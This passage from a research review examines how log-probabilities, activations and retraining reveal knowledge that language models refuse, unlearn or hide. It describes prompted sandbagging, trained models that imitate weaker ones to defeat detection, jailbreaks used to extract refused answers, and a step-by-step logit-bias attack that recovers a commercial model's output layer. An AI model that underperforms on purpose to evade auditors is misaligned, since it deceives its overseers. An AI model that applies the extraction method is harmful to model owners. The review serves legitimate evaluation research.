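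The same paper contains a stricter test. When a model was going to reply "unsure", the researchers removed that token and other uninformative ones, took the most likely token left, and let the model continue from there. It then had to write out the whole answer. The results for popular DBpedia subjects were much more modest than Hits@100:

| Model | Correct normally | Correct with "unsure" removed | Hits@100 |
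|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.8% | 13.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.2% | 23.0% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2-72B | 17.3% | 20.1% | 90.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 16.7% | 73.8% |

Llama-3-70B made the largest gain in the study, more than doubling its score. Mistral-7B hardly improved. Llama-3-8B gained less than four points, although more than half of its replies to DBpedia questions were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. Some models therefore do hold correct answers beneath "unsure", but the test recovered far fewer of them than a high Hits@100 suggests. Some of the recovered answers could also be lucky guesses, since the models had to answer.

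The test also follows only the most likely token, so it would miss a correct answer ranked third or fourth. The true amount of knowledge beneath these refusals probably lies between the gains from the test and the Hits@k scores. Rerunning the Hits@k measurement with exact matching and with matched wrong answers would narrow the range.

### Whether refusals track missing knowledge

If a model refused only the questions it could not answer, there would be no suppressed answers to recover. To test how close models come to this, researchers need to measure how likely a model is to refuse a question, even when it ends up answering.

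Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, add up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusals:

P(refuse | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every refusal y in the list

Here x is the prompt, and P(y | x) is the probability that the model's reply opens with y. The list includes "I cannot", "I apologize" and "It is not ethical". A refusal that opens with a phrase not on the list adds nothing to the sum. The list contains both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", so a reply that opens with the longer phrase is counted twice. An evaluator who wants a true probability should keep only the shorter of two such phrases.

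Lu and colleagues used the measure to study models that refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. It can also detect a tendency to refuse when a model still answers. As they trained a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, its refusal probability on ordinary prompts, including one asking what happens when a hurricane forms, rose to about 10%, although the quality of its replies held up.

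*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the first token of the response to predict whether a model will answer or refuse. It subtracts the highest logit among tokens that open an "I don't know" from the highest among tokens that open an answer. Log-probabilities give the same difference, provided both tokens are on the list. In the worked example, the difference is −2.66 − (−0.11) = −2.55, which is negative, so the model leans toward refusing. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

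The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. But the models still leaned toward answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites evidence that training models to reason makes them worse at declining such questions.

A model that refuses too much leaves some of its knowledge hidden. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this error together with refusing too little in 16 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. They let each model refuse questions, then asked the refused ones again with instructions to answer them all. From the two rounds they estimated a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it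 wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

Five open-weight models had an average index of 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia and 0.32 on a test that included questions whose accompanying text did not contain the answer. Refusals are thus a real but weak sign that a model lacks the knowledge. Telling models to be more cautious made them refuse more often but hardly changed the index.

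Pan and colleagues' second round needs only written answers. When a model outputs "unsure" because its instructions allow it, an evaluator can often ask again without that option. Log-probabilities are more useful when the model keeps refusing.

Removing a refusal may also reveal nothing. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) pushed Qwen3-1.7B away from refusing by altering its internal vector. At the strongest push, the model wrongly answered 77% of the 30 questions it had refused and still refused 17%, so it answered at most 6% correctly. All 30 were about events after its training data ended, so there was little knowledge to find. Some option always ranks highest once the refusal is gone, and in a case like this it would usually be wrong, so the evaluator needs a baseline for guessing.

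Kazei also found that a refusal-like opening does not always lead to a refusal. When he pushed the same model toward refusing questions it had answered wrongly, nearly all its replies opened like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals. The model could begin with "As of 2024" and still give an answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, which did not interfere with the model, the first token was a much better guide to whether the model would refuse.

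### Refusals on safety grounds

A model may also refuse because it has learned not to answer. The wording often doesn't show why the model refused, and the two kinds of refusal share some internal computation. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of closely matched requests for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In a typical pair, one request might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which the model cannot know, and the other for a real person's number, which it should not give out. Each set also had a harmless, answerable version of both requests.

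The researchers measured how the internal vector changed between the answerable version and the refused one. The changes for the two kinds of refusal pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical directions. A classifier trained to recognize safety refusals also recognized refusals from ignorance with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on refusals from ignorance recognized safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds separated mainly in the models' later layers. An evaluator who sees only that "I" has a probability of 0.90 therefore can't tell which kind of refusal it is, and has to change the request to find out.

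There is good evidence that training can suppress knowledge without removing it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, the models often refused or stated falsehoods, but they sometimes answered correctly, so they had the facts. When asked to judge their own answers, they spotted the falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. This test resembles P(True), the score in *Inside-Out* that comes from asking a model whether a proposed answer is correct. But the study worked from written answers, so it doesn't show how highly the models ranked the tokens for the suppressed facts.

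A 2023 study reported that answers to harmful requests can remain at lower ranks beneath a refusal. The evidence from token rankings is much thinner for safety refusals than for "unsure". None of the studies above combines safety refusals with known answers, matched wrong options and rotated letters, and the inference requires all four.

### Deliberately low scores

A model that underperforms on purpose may give a wrong answer instead of refusing. There is then no refusal to remove, so the evaluator has to look for signs that the model still recognizes the right option.

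Cacioli's earlier experiment found that Llama-3-8B, when told to underperform, moved many of its answers to options E and F. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), he rotated the ten answer options in each of 2,000 questions. The model still chose E about half the time, even though the rotation had put different answers there. Its accuracy was 72% when the correct answer was under E and 4% when it was under A. When the model answered honestly, its overall accuracy was 38%, and rotation made almost no difference.

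These results suggest that some knowledge still influenced the model's choice. It picked E for about 50% of all questions but for 72% of those where E was correct. If the content had no effect on its choice, the two rates would have been about the same. Averaging each answer's score over all rotations cancels out a fixed preference for a letter, so log-probabilities might recover how the model ranks the answers. This remains untested, because Cacioli recorded only the chosen letters and only one of his three small models followed the instruction to underperform.

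A more capable model could hide its knowledge better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to detect them. According to Cacioli, the trained models imitated weaker models well enough to defeat detection methods based on accuracy. If a model also imitated a weaker model's token probabilities, its log-probabilities would show no more knowledge than its answers.

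## When token probabilities miss or misstate what a model knows

Log-probabilities describe what a model is likely to write next at one position in one text. If the correct answer ranks low there, the model is unlikely to write it next, but the answer may still be stored in the weights.

The clearest evidence comes from machine unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget material such as private data or hazardous knowledge. Researchers choose a forget set of material to remove and a retain set of material to keep. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one that was never trained on the forget set. Because the researchers know what the model could answer before unlearning, they can check whether a low probability afterward means that the knowledge is gone.

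### Facts that come back after retraining

Ordinary training lowers a loss, which is the negative log-probability of the training text. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, raises the loss on the forget set instead. A common variant called gradient difference also protects the retain set, by minimizing

Loss = −Loss(forget set) + α × Loss(retain set)

where α sets the weight of the retain set. This training directly pushes down the log-probabilities of the forgotten text. Low log-probabilities afterwards show that the training met its target, but they are poor evidence that the facts are gone.

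*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a stricter standard. If unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should look the same as they would if the true year had been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning and the correct answer should be zero.

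Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested it by retraining. They collected facts that reveal little about each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and made Llama-3-8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the questions and tested it on another 157. Retraining could not easily teach the model the answers to the 157, but it could undo a general habit of hiding such answers. They measured

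Recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, at settings where the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. Even after perfect removal, the rate would be above zero, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 60%, guessing would give a rate of 42%, well below 88%.

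Two checks support their reading. In the first, they took a model that had never seen any of the invented birthdays and retrained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the others reached at most 31%, so the retraining taught it very little. In the second, they taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. The facts must still have been in the first half, yet accuracy fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

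The method did not always recover the facts. When the model had learned the birthdays in a short extra round of training, the recovery rate after two of the three unlearning methods was below 35%, not far above guessing. Either these facts were easier to remove or the retraining failed to recover them. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short round of training changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easy to reverse.

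Other studies find that forgotten material returns. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied six unlearning methods to the language model Yi-6B. One method lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the setting, and one pass of retraining restored it to about 77%. This retraining used the forget set itself, so some of the recovery could be new learning. *BLUR* (2025) reports that retraining on barely related text brought back some of the original answers for every method and dataset it tested, although closely related text brought back more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that retraining on harmless data, separate from the target facts, also tends to restore them.

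Some forgetting appears to last. When Xu and colleagues applied many unlearning requests in a row, retraining sometimes failed to restore the lost accuracy. In those cases, the model had usually lost much of its other knowledge too, but they found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that such tests can teach a model the answers they are supposed to uncover. They used a popular test about invented authors that was written after the model Phi-1.5 was released. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of those authors, and its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly. Facts about one invented person can't reveal facts about another, so the questions must contain patterns that give away the answers.

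This objection is strongest against studies without a control model that never learned the facts, and weaker against Deeb and Roger's birthday test, which had one. It also doesn't easily explain a result that Feng and colleagues themselves cite. An unlearned model scored 29.9% on questions about hazardous biology. Its score rose to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%, after retraining on five examples from the retain set, which could hardly have taught it that much biology.

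### Comparing output probabilities with internal activations

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compares 20 ways to check whether unlearning has worked, including several based on token probabilities. The comparison used versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and facts about invented authors.

Their own method relies on activation patching, which means copying an internal vector from one model into another while the second model runs. The receiving model knows the fact. Lee and colleagues first replace its vector at one layer with the vector from a model that never learned the fact, and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer drops. They then do the same with the vector from the unlearned model. If unlearning has removed the fact from that layer, the two drops should be about equal:

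Share erased at a layer = (drop with the unlearned model's vector) / (drop with the vector of a model that never learned the fact)

For one answer, "historical fiction", the drops at layer 13 were 0.299 and 1.299, so unlearning had erased about 23% of the information there. The average over all relevant layers, weighted by each layer's contribution, was 21%.

Another method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to the vector from an earlier layer to show which tokens would be most probable if the model stopped there. For the same answer, it indicated that 80% was gone. Unlearning had changed the vectors so that the output layer could no longer decode the answer from them directly, but the later layers of the receiving model could still use them. If the logit lens can miss an answer that later layers can still use, a low probability at the end of the computation is even weaker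 evidence of erasure.

Lee and colleagues tested each measure in two ways. First, they used ROC-AUC to score how well it separated 30 models trained on the facts from 30 trained without them. Second, from 150 unlearned models, they selected those that had kept most of their general ability and counted as successfully unlearned by that measure, then retrained them once on the forgotten facts. If the facts were really gone, the measure should change about as much as it does when a model learns them for the first time, which would give a score of 1.

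| Measure | Telling trained from untrained models | Stability under retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.816 | 0.642 |
| Truth ratio (correct answers compared with wrong ones) | 0.947 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.812 |
| Activation patching | 0.971 | 0.900 |

The truth ratio did much better than the plain probability in the first test, which supports ranking an answer against wrong alternatives instead of looking at its probability alone. It even beat the logit lens. But nobody had tried to make those models hide anything. Among models that had undergone unlearning, the truth ratio was the least stable of the four. Token probabilities can therefore be a good measure of whether a model learned a fact and still fail once training has targeted that fact.

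Training a model to reply "I don't know" left the most information in place. Activation patching showed that in one such model, the training had erased only 8% of the information on average. The figure was 62% for yes/no questions, but 5% or less for names, book titles and other details. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a denial of a yes/no answer but is unrelated in meaning to someone's name, so in that case the training changes only the output.

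These results come from one small model and from facts taught in a short extra round of training, a kind of fact that Deeb and Roger found harder to recover. The method also requires a copy of the model from before unlearning, which a developer would have but an outside evaluator usually would not.

### Refused answers in the activations

Refusal training may leave even more intact, since it aims to stop a model from answering, not to remove what the model knows. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations contain the answers it refuses to give. They asked three small open-weight models for numbers such as the average IQ or divorce rate of people in an occupation. The models refused 63% of these questions on average.

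The researchers used jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's refusals, to get the answers. One jailbreak showed the model five similar questions with invented answers, and it worked every time. The researchers then gave the models a harmless sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the occupation, country or person, and recorded the internal vector at the end. They trained a linear probe, which reads the vector much as the classifier in *Inside-Out* does, to predict the number the jailbreak had produced.

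For the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. A correlation of 0.7 means the probe accounts for about half the variation in the answers. Correlations were lower for the two smaller models, though many were around 0.6. Probes worked best for countries and occupations and less well for political leaders and invented people.

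Probes trained on the base models, the versions from before refusal training, often worked on the later versions too, which suggests that the training left much of the underlying information in place. The probes' predictions also correlated with how the models ranked occupations when asked to compare two at a time, at above 0.7 for both IQ and the percentage of women. However, Gemma-2-9B refused only 10% of the direct questions about the percentage of women, compared with 80% of those about IQ, so only the IQ result provides much evidence about refused information.

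The probes predict what a model would say, which may be false. Many of the questions have no reliable answer, and the researchers did not check the numbers against any reliable answers. The study shows that a model's opinions can be read even when it refuses to answer, which is a weaker finding than showing that its knowledge can be read. The probes also revealed nothing that text could not, because the researchers needed the jailbroken answers to train them.

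### What each level of access recovered

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* compares text-based methods with methods that read activations. It tests them on three kinds of model, which conceal a secret word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender, respectively. In each trial, a smaller model receives the output of one method and must guess the secret.

The most effective methods did not require access to the model's internals. The researchers wrote the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it, or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. These methods revealed the instruction and the gender in over 90% of trials. In preliminary tests on the gender model, the success rate ranged from 45% to 88% depending on which of ten openings was used, compared with 50% for guessing.

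Methods that read activations also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations during the refusal may not contain it. These methods worked better when the model was using the secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability (2025)*, a model gave hints about the word "smile" without ever writing it, and the logit lens showed a clear peak in the probability of "smile" around layers 30 to 37.

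A low rank can mislead, as it did with the secret word "gold". When the researchers forced the model to complete "What I'm hiding is:", it rarely wrote "gold" and often wrote a wrong word, such as "secret". When they used the same opening but asked for the word in another language, the model revealed it far more often. They think training had suppressed the English token but not its translations. An evaluator who checked only the probability of "gold" would probably have concluded that the model did not know the word.

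Repeated sampling can also bring out what the most likely reply omits. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, sampled unlearned models many times and scored the most revealing reply out of k. If each reply has a probability p of containing the answer, then

P(at least one of k replies contains the answer) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An answer with a probability of 1% has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 64 replies. On three standard tests, almost every existing method leaked more as k, the number of sampled replies, grew. Often only the first token of the answer was unlikely, and once sampling had produced it, the model completed the rest with high confidence.

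The results at each level of access were:

| Access | What researchers recovered | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers that unlearned models left out of their most likely reply (Reisizadeh and colleagues) | Many samples per question |
| Text, with control over how the reply begins | Two of three kinds of secret, in over 90% of trials (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*) | An interface that accepts the start of a reply |
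| Token probabilities | Whether a model had learned a set of facts, but not reliably after unlearning (Lee and colleagues) | Scores for right and wrong answers chosen by the evaluator |
| Activations | Many refused answers, with correlations around 0.7 in the best model (Shrivastava and Holtzman) | Example answers to train a probe |
| Weights | At least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from the original training (Deeb and Roger) | Retraining on related facts |

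The figures come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They show that more access to a model doesn't always reveal more, since a forced opening can reveal a secret that the activations during a refusal do not contain. Deeb and Roger describe a similar case in which probes failed on models unlearned with a method called RMU, although jailbreaks could still extract the information. Retraining is the strictest of these tests, but even if it failed to recover the facts, that would not prove they were gone.

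### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and an evaluator could read the token probabilities before or after these steps. Probabilities read before these steps show what the model would answer immediately, so they miss anything it has to work out. They can also miss facts the model has stored, which would explain why meaningless filler before the answer helped in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment.

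After the reasoning, the final answer mostly repeats a conclusion that is already in the text. The model's overall probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose a model concludes B in 70% of its attempts and C in 30%, then states whichever conclusion it reached with a probability of 0.99. A single attempt would show either B or C at 0.99, so an evaluator could not infer the 70/30 split from it. Estimating the split would take many runs, and counting the written answers would then work almost as well as averaging their probabilities, so log-probabilities would lose most of their advantage over sampling.

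The same problem arises when looking for suppressed knowledge. If the model's reasoning ends in a decision to refuse or to give a wrong answer, the probabilities that follow will mostly reflect that decision. The evaluator could skip the reasoning and force an immediate answer, but would then miss anything the model can work out only by reasoning.

Skills are even harder to measure with token probabilities, because they have no single answer token to look up. Many different programs can solve the same task. If a working program is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.95, it would write that exact program about once in 28,500 attempts, even if nearly every program it writes works. The probability is low because it is spread over many alternatives, so it doesn't measure the model's ability.

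The other methods don't yet show whether a model has a skill, so an evaluator still has to get the model to attempt the task. Lee and colleagues leave open how activation patching would extend to multi-step reasoning. Deeb and Roger point out that their test needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, and that a skill such as coding is hard to divide that way.

### High ranks without knowledge

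Token probabilities can also suggest knowledge that a model lacks. One cause is a bias toward a certain option, such as E in Cacioli's experiment. Rotating the options exposes this bias.

Common words are another cause. "Secret" is a natural way to finish "What I'm hiding is:", so its high probability after those words reveals nothing about what the model was hiding. Averages over many tokens can mislead too. *ReLearn (2025)* notes that an unlearned model can produce repetitive nonsense and still have a good average token probability, because each repetition is easy to predict from the last. As in the earlier check on common names, an evaluator can also score the answer after a neutral question of the same kind, then take the difference:

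Gain = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral question)

If an answer has a probability of 0.07 after the real question and 0.05 after the neutral one, the gain is −2.66 − (−3.00) = 0.34. The real question made the answer only 1.4 times as likely, so most of its probability came from the kind of question asked.

Questions can also contain hints. Reisizadeh and colleagues, for example, ask which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669. A control model trained without the news article gave this number in at least one of 64 samples, probably because new route numbers often resemble old ones. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 64 samples. Evaluators who sample many times therefore need a control model, or at least a count of how often equally plausible wrong answers appear.

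A prompt designed to unlock a model's knowledge can also supply some of it. Feng and colleagues used an algorithm to find a string of tokens that raised a model's score on hazardous biology from 39.9% to 53.8% when placed before each question. The model had not gone through unlearning, so the higher score did not come from reversing it. They estimate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, and that the answers to 55% of the test's roughly 1,300 questions would take about 1,430. These estimates show only that the answers could fit in a string of that length. The researchers also used a copy of the model heavily trained on the test questions to find the string, which made it easier for answers to get into the string than in a normal evaluation.

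Even a genuine recovery can be limited to one answer format. Feng and colleagues found that such strings restored nearly all of the unlearned models' lost accuracy when the researchers took the most likely option letter as the answer, but helped little when the models had to produce the answer as text. A model may therefore be able to pick out an answer that it could not write.

Finally, the test questions may have been in the training data. The model could then rank the right answer first from memory and know little else about the subject. Rotating the options can reveal that a model memorized the answer letters, but detecting memorized wording requires new questions about the same facts. Token probabilities can partly check for leaked questions, because models tend to assign unusually high probabilities to text from their training data. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, four measures based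 on this idea distinguished models trained on a set of texts from models that were not, with ROC-AUC values from 0.82 to 0.91. A single leaked question would be harder to detect than a whole set of texts.

### What an evaluator can conclude

The table assumes that the interface reports the model's own probabilities.

| What the evaluator sees | What this permits the evaluator to conclude | What remains open |
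|---|---|---|
| The correct answer ranks high on one question | The model favours this answer after this prompt | Whether it knows the answer, guessed it, took a hint from the question or favours a common word |
| Correct answers rank high on many new questions, above equally plausible wrong answers, in every order and wording | The model has information about many of the answers, even if it refuses to give them | Which of them it knows, why it refuses, and whether it could use the information in a longer task |
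| The correct answer ranks low | The model is unlikely to write this answer at this position after this prompt | Whether the knowledge is absent, or whether reasoning, another wording or language, or retraining would bring it out |
| The correct answer is missing from the top k | Its probability is no higher than that of the last token on the list | Whether it ranks just below the list or has almost no probability, and how it compares with other missing answers |
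| The interface returns no probabilities | Nothing about the model's knowledge | Everything that the probabilities might have shown |

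## Recovering a model's output layer from its log-probabilities

Although log-probabilities are uncertain evidence of what a model knows, they give precise information about its output layer. With enough of them, an outsider can find the model's hidden dimension, or width, and then the output layer itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues published this finding in 2024, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta published it independently the same year in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Both teams queried commercial interfaces that have since changed, so their methods are partly obsolete, but the mathematics still holds for any model with the same kind of output layer.

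### Four tokens and two numbers

As an equation, the output layer's computation is:

z = W x

Here x is the internal vector of d numbers, z is the list of logits, and W is the output layer, which has one row of d weights per token. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying each number in x by the matching weight in that token's row and adding the products.

Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of two:

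| Token | Row of W | Logit when x = (1, 2) | Logit when x = (2, 1) | Logit when x = (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The third list of logits is the sum of the first two, because (3, 3) is the sum of (1, 2) and (2, 1). For any prompt, the internal vector is some pair (a, b), so the logits are a, b, a + b and a − b. The four logits can therefore vary in only two independent ways, rather than four. For example, the model could never produce the logits 1, 2, 3 and 4, because if the first two are 1 and 2, the last must be −1.

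An outsider who has seen the first two lists can use this without knowing W. Suppose a new prompt gives A a logit of 4 and B a logit of 5. The only combination of the two known lists with those values is twice the first plus the second, so C's logit must be 9 and D's must be −1. Finlayson and colleagues proposed collecting d complete lists, after which they would need only about d logits to fill in any new one. They estimated that this would make complete lists about 25 times cheaper for gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model they studied.

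Real models have the same structure on a larger scale. The model gpt-oss-120b has a width of 2,880, so every list it produces is a combination of any 2,880 independent ones.

Interfaces return log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by a constant that depends on the prompt. Subtracting each list's average removes the constant. The three toy lists become (−0.25, 0.75, 1.75, −2.25), (0.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75) and (0, 0, 3, −3), and the third is still the sum of the first two.

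### Finding the width in rounded data

If the numbers were exact, an outsider could find the width by counting independent lists. But rounding errors make every new list look slightly independent of the others, so both teams used singular value decomposition. This method finds a set of perpendicular directions and measures how far the lists extend in each one. These measurements are called singular values.

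The three toy lists of logits have singular values of 9, 1.73 and 0. Two of these values are above zero, so the width is two. If an error changes A's logit in the third list from 3 to 3.01, the singular values become 9.00, 1.73 and 0.005. None is zero any more, but the largest proportional drop still comes after the second value. The first value is about five times the second, and the second is over 300 times the third.

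Carlini and colleagues looked for the same drop in Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width (d) of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, each new prompt added another large singular value, so they could not tell how wide the model was. With more prompts, the number of large values stopped growing. Finding the width requires logits for only slightly more than d tokens, far fewer than the full vocabulary needed to recover the layer.

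Their first lemma states when the count is correct. Let Q be the matrix whose columns are the lists of logits, and H the matrix whose columns are the internal vectors behind them, so that Q = WH. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns. Then:

d ≥ rank(Q), and d = rank(Q) if W and H both have rank d

H has only d rows, so its rank can't exceed d, and multiplying by W can't increase that rank. The count therefore never exceeds the width if the data are exact. It can be lower if the internal vectors don't span all d dimensions, or if some columns of W are linearly dependent.

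GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model with public weights, came close to such a case. Its width is 768, but the method returned 757. The researchers examined the model's internal vectors for 10,000 queries and found only 757 distinct directions at the usual numerical precision. At higher precision all 768 appeared, but the last dozen or so had far smaller singular values than the rest, so the method had measured the width that the model effectively used. On five other open models, the method was off by at most one. It returned 1,599 instead of 1,600 for GPT-2 XL, 2,047 instead of 2,048 for Pythia-1.4B, and the true widths for Pythia-6.9B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B.

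The singular values can also reveal whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, the two common methods of normalizing the internal vector. Most models do this just before the output layer to control the vector's size. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, which removes one dimension, although a learned constant usually restores it. If an outsider subtracts the average list of logits from every list, the constant cancels and the number of large singular values drops by one. With RMSNorm, the number stays the same. Carlini and colleagues saw the drop in two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which showed that both used LayerNorm.

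### Why the layer comes with an unknown matrix

The second lemma concerns the weights. Singular value decomposition writes Q as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are the directions it has found, Σ contains the singular values, and V describes how the lists combine. Keeping only the d large singular values and multiplying both sides by V gives

UΣ = QV = WHV = WG, where G = HV

An outsider can compute UΣ from the lists alone. It equals the real output layer multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix G, so the outsider recovers the layer only up to a change of coordinates.

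The lemma also states that nobody can recover W exactly from the logits of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. To see why in the toy model, suppose we double the first number in every internal vector and halve the first weight in every row of W. For the first prompt, the internal vector changes from (1, 2) to (2, 2), and A's row changes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), but the four logits are still 1, 2, 3 and −1. If the earlier layers change to match, the new model has different weights but gives the same output for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues proved that all common transformer designs allow changes of this kind. Normalization restricts them by fixing the vector's length, which rules out stretching. But rotations preserve length, so an outsider still can't tell a model from a rotated version.

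In principle, normalization also helps the attacker, because it places the internal vectors on a sphere, which the output layer stretches into an ellipsoid (an oval in many dimensions). An attacker who worked out the ellipsoid's exact shape could narrow G down to a rotation, which would roughly halve the number of unknowns. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, did this for a toy model of width 64 and recovered the layer almost perfectly, up to a rotation.

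For large models, the cost is much higher. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that the necessary lists would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The second figure would pay for nearly 11 million lists. Known methods for fitting the ellipsoid also take time proportional to the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Based on the paper's rough extrapolation from widths of up to 256, fitting the ellipsoid for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years.

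Carlini and colleagues suggest another way to find G. Companies often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, so each weight can take only a few values. Only one of the possible versions of the layer should fit those values. Finding it is very hard in general, but some cases could be easier.

For some purposes, G doesn't matter. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that a complete list of log-probabilities determines the model's final internal vector up to multiplication by a square matrix. A linear classifier can work in any coordinates, so someone with complete lists could train one on the final internal vector, much as *Inside-Out* did with activations, but without needing access to them. Complete lists reveal more than the short lists that most evaluators can get, but they would still lack any signal that is present in earlier layers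 and gone by the last one.

### From five entries to a complete list

OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but users could apply a logit bias to up to 300 tokens. A large bias could push any chosen token into the top five.

However, the bias also changes the denominator of the softmax, so it shifts every log-probability in the reply. Both teams got around this with a reference token, R, to which they added no bias. If they added a bias B to token i, the interface returned

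log p(i) = zᵢ + B − S

log p(R) = z_R − S

where S is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Subtracting the second line from the first removes S:

zᵢ − z_R = log p(i) − log p(R) − B

Suppose the toy model gives tokens A, B, C and D logits of 1, 2, 3 and −1, and its interface shows only the top two tokens. C is the most likely token, so it can serve as the reference. D is the least likely and doesn't appear. Adding a bias of 10 raises D's logit to 9, and the interface then shows log-probabilities of −0.004 for D and −6.004 for C. The difference is 6, and subtracting the bias gives −4, which is D's original logit minus C's. Repeating the procedure for A and B gives their logits relative to C.

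Each reply had room for five tokens, including the reference token, so each query revealed the logits of four others. A full list of logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore required 25,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues reduced this number by forcing the model to write the same token repeatedly. They could read four more logits at each position, and each position counted as a new prompt because the text before it was longer. In their tests, the basic reference-token method recovered logits accurate to about 23 bits, or roughly seven decimal digits.

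Finlayson and colleagues had more trouble with OpenAI's interface in 2024, because the same query could return different log-probabilities, as if several slightly different copies of the model were taking turns to answer. The researchers identified which copy had answered by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens. They left those two tokens unbiased, since biasing other tokens doesn't change that difference. But including them left only three useful places in each reply. With four copies, a complete list of log-probabilities would take about 133,000 queries instead of 25,000.

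### What the two teams recovered

Carlini and colleagues had permission from OpenAI to test five of its models. These were the results, with costs in US dollars:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
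| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. The team recovered the whole output layers of ada and babbage for under $20 in total. According to one passage in the paper, the full attack worked on all five models, but the team writes in the detailed results that it did not run the attack on the other three, to protect their weights.

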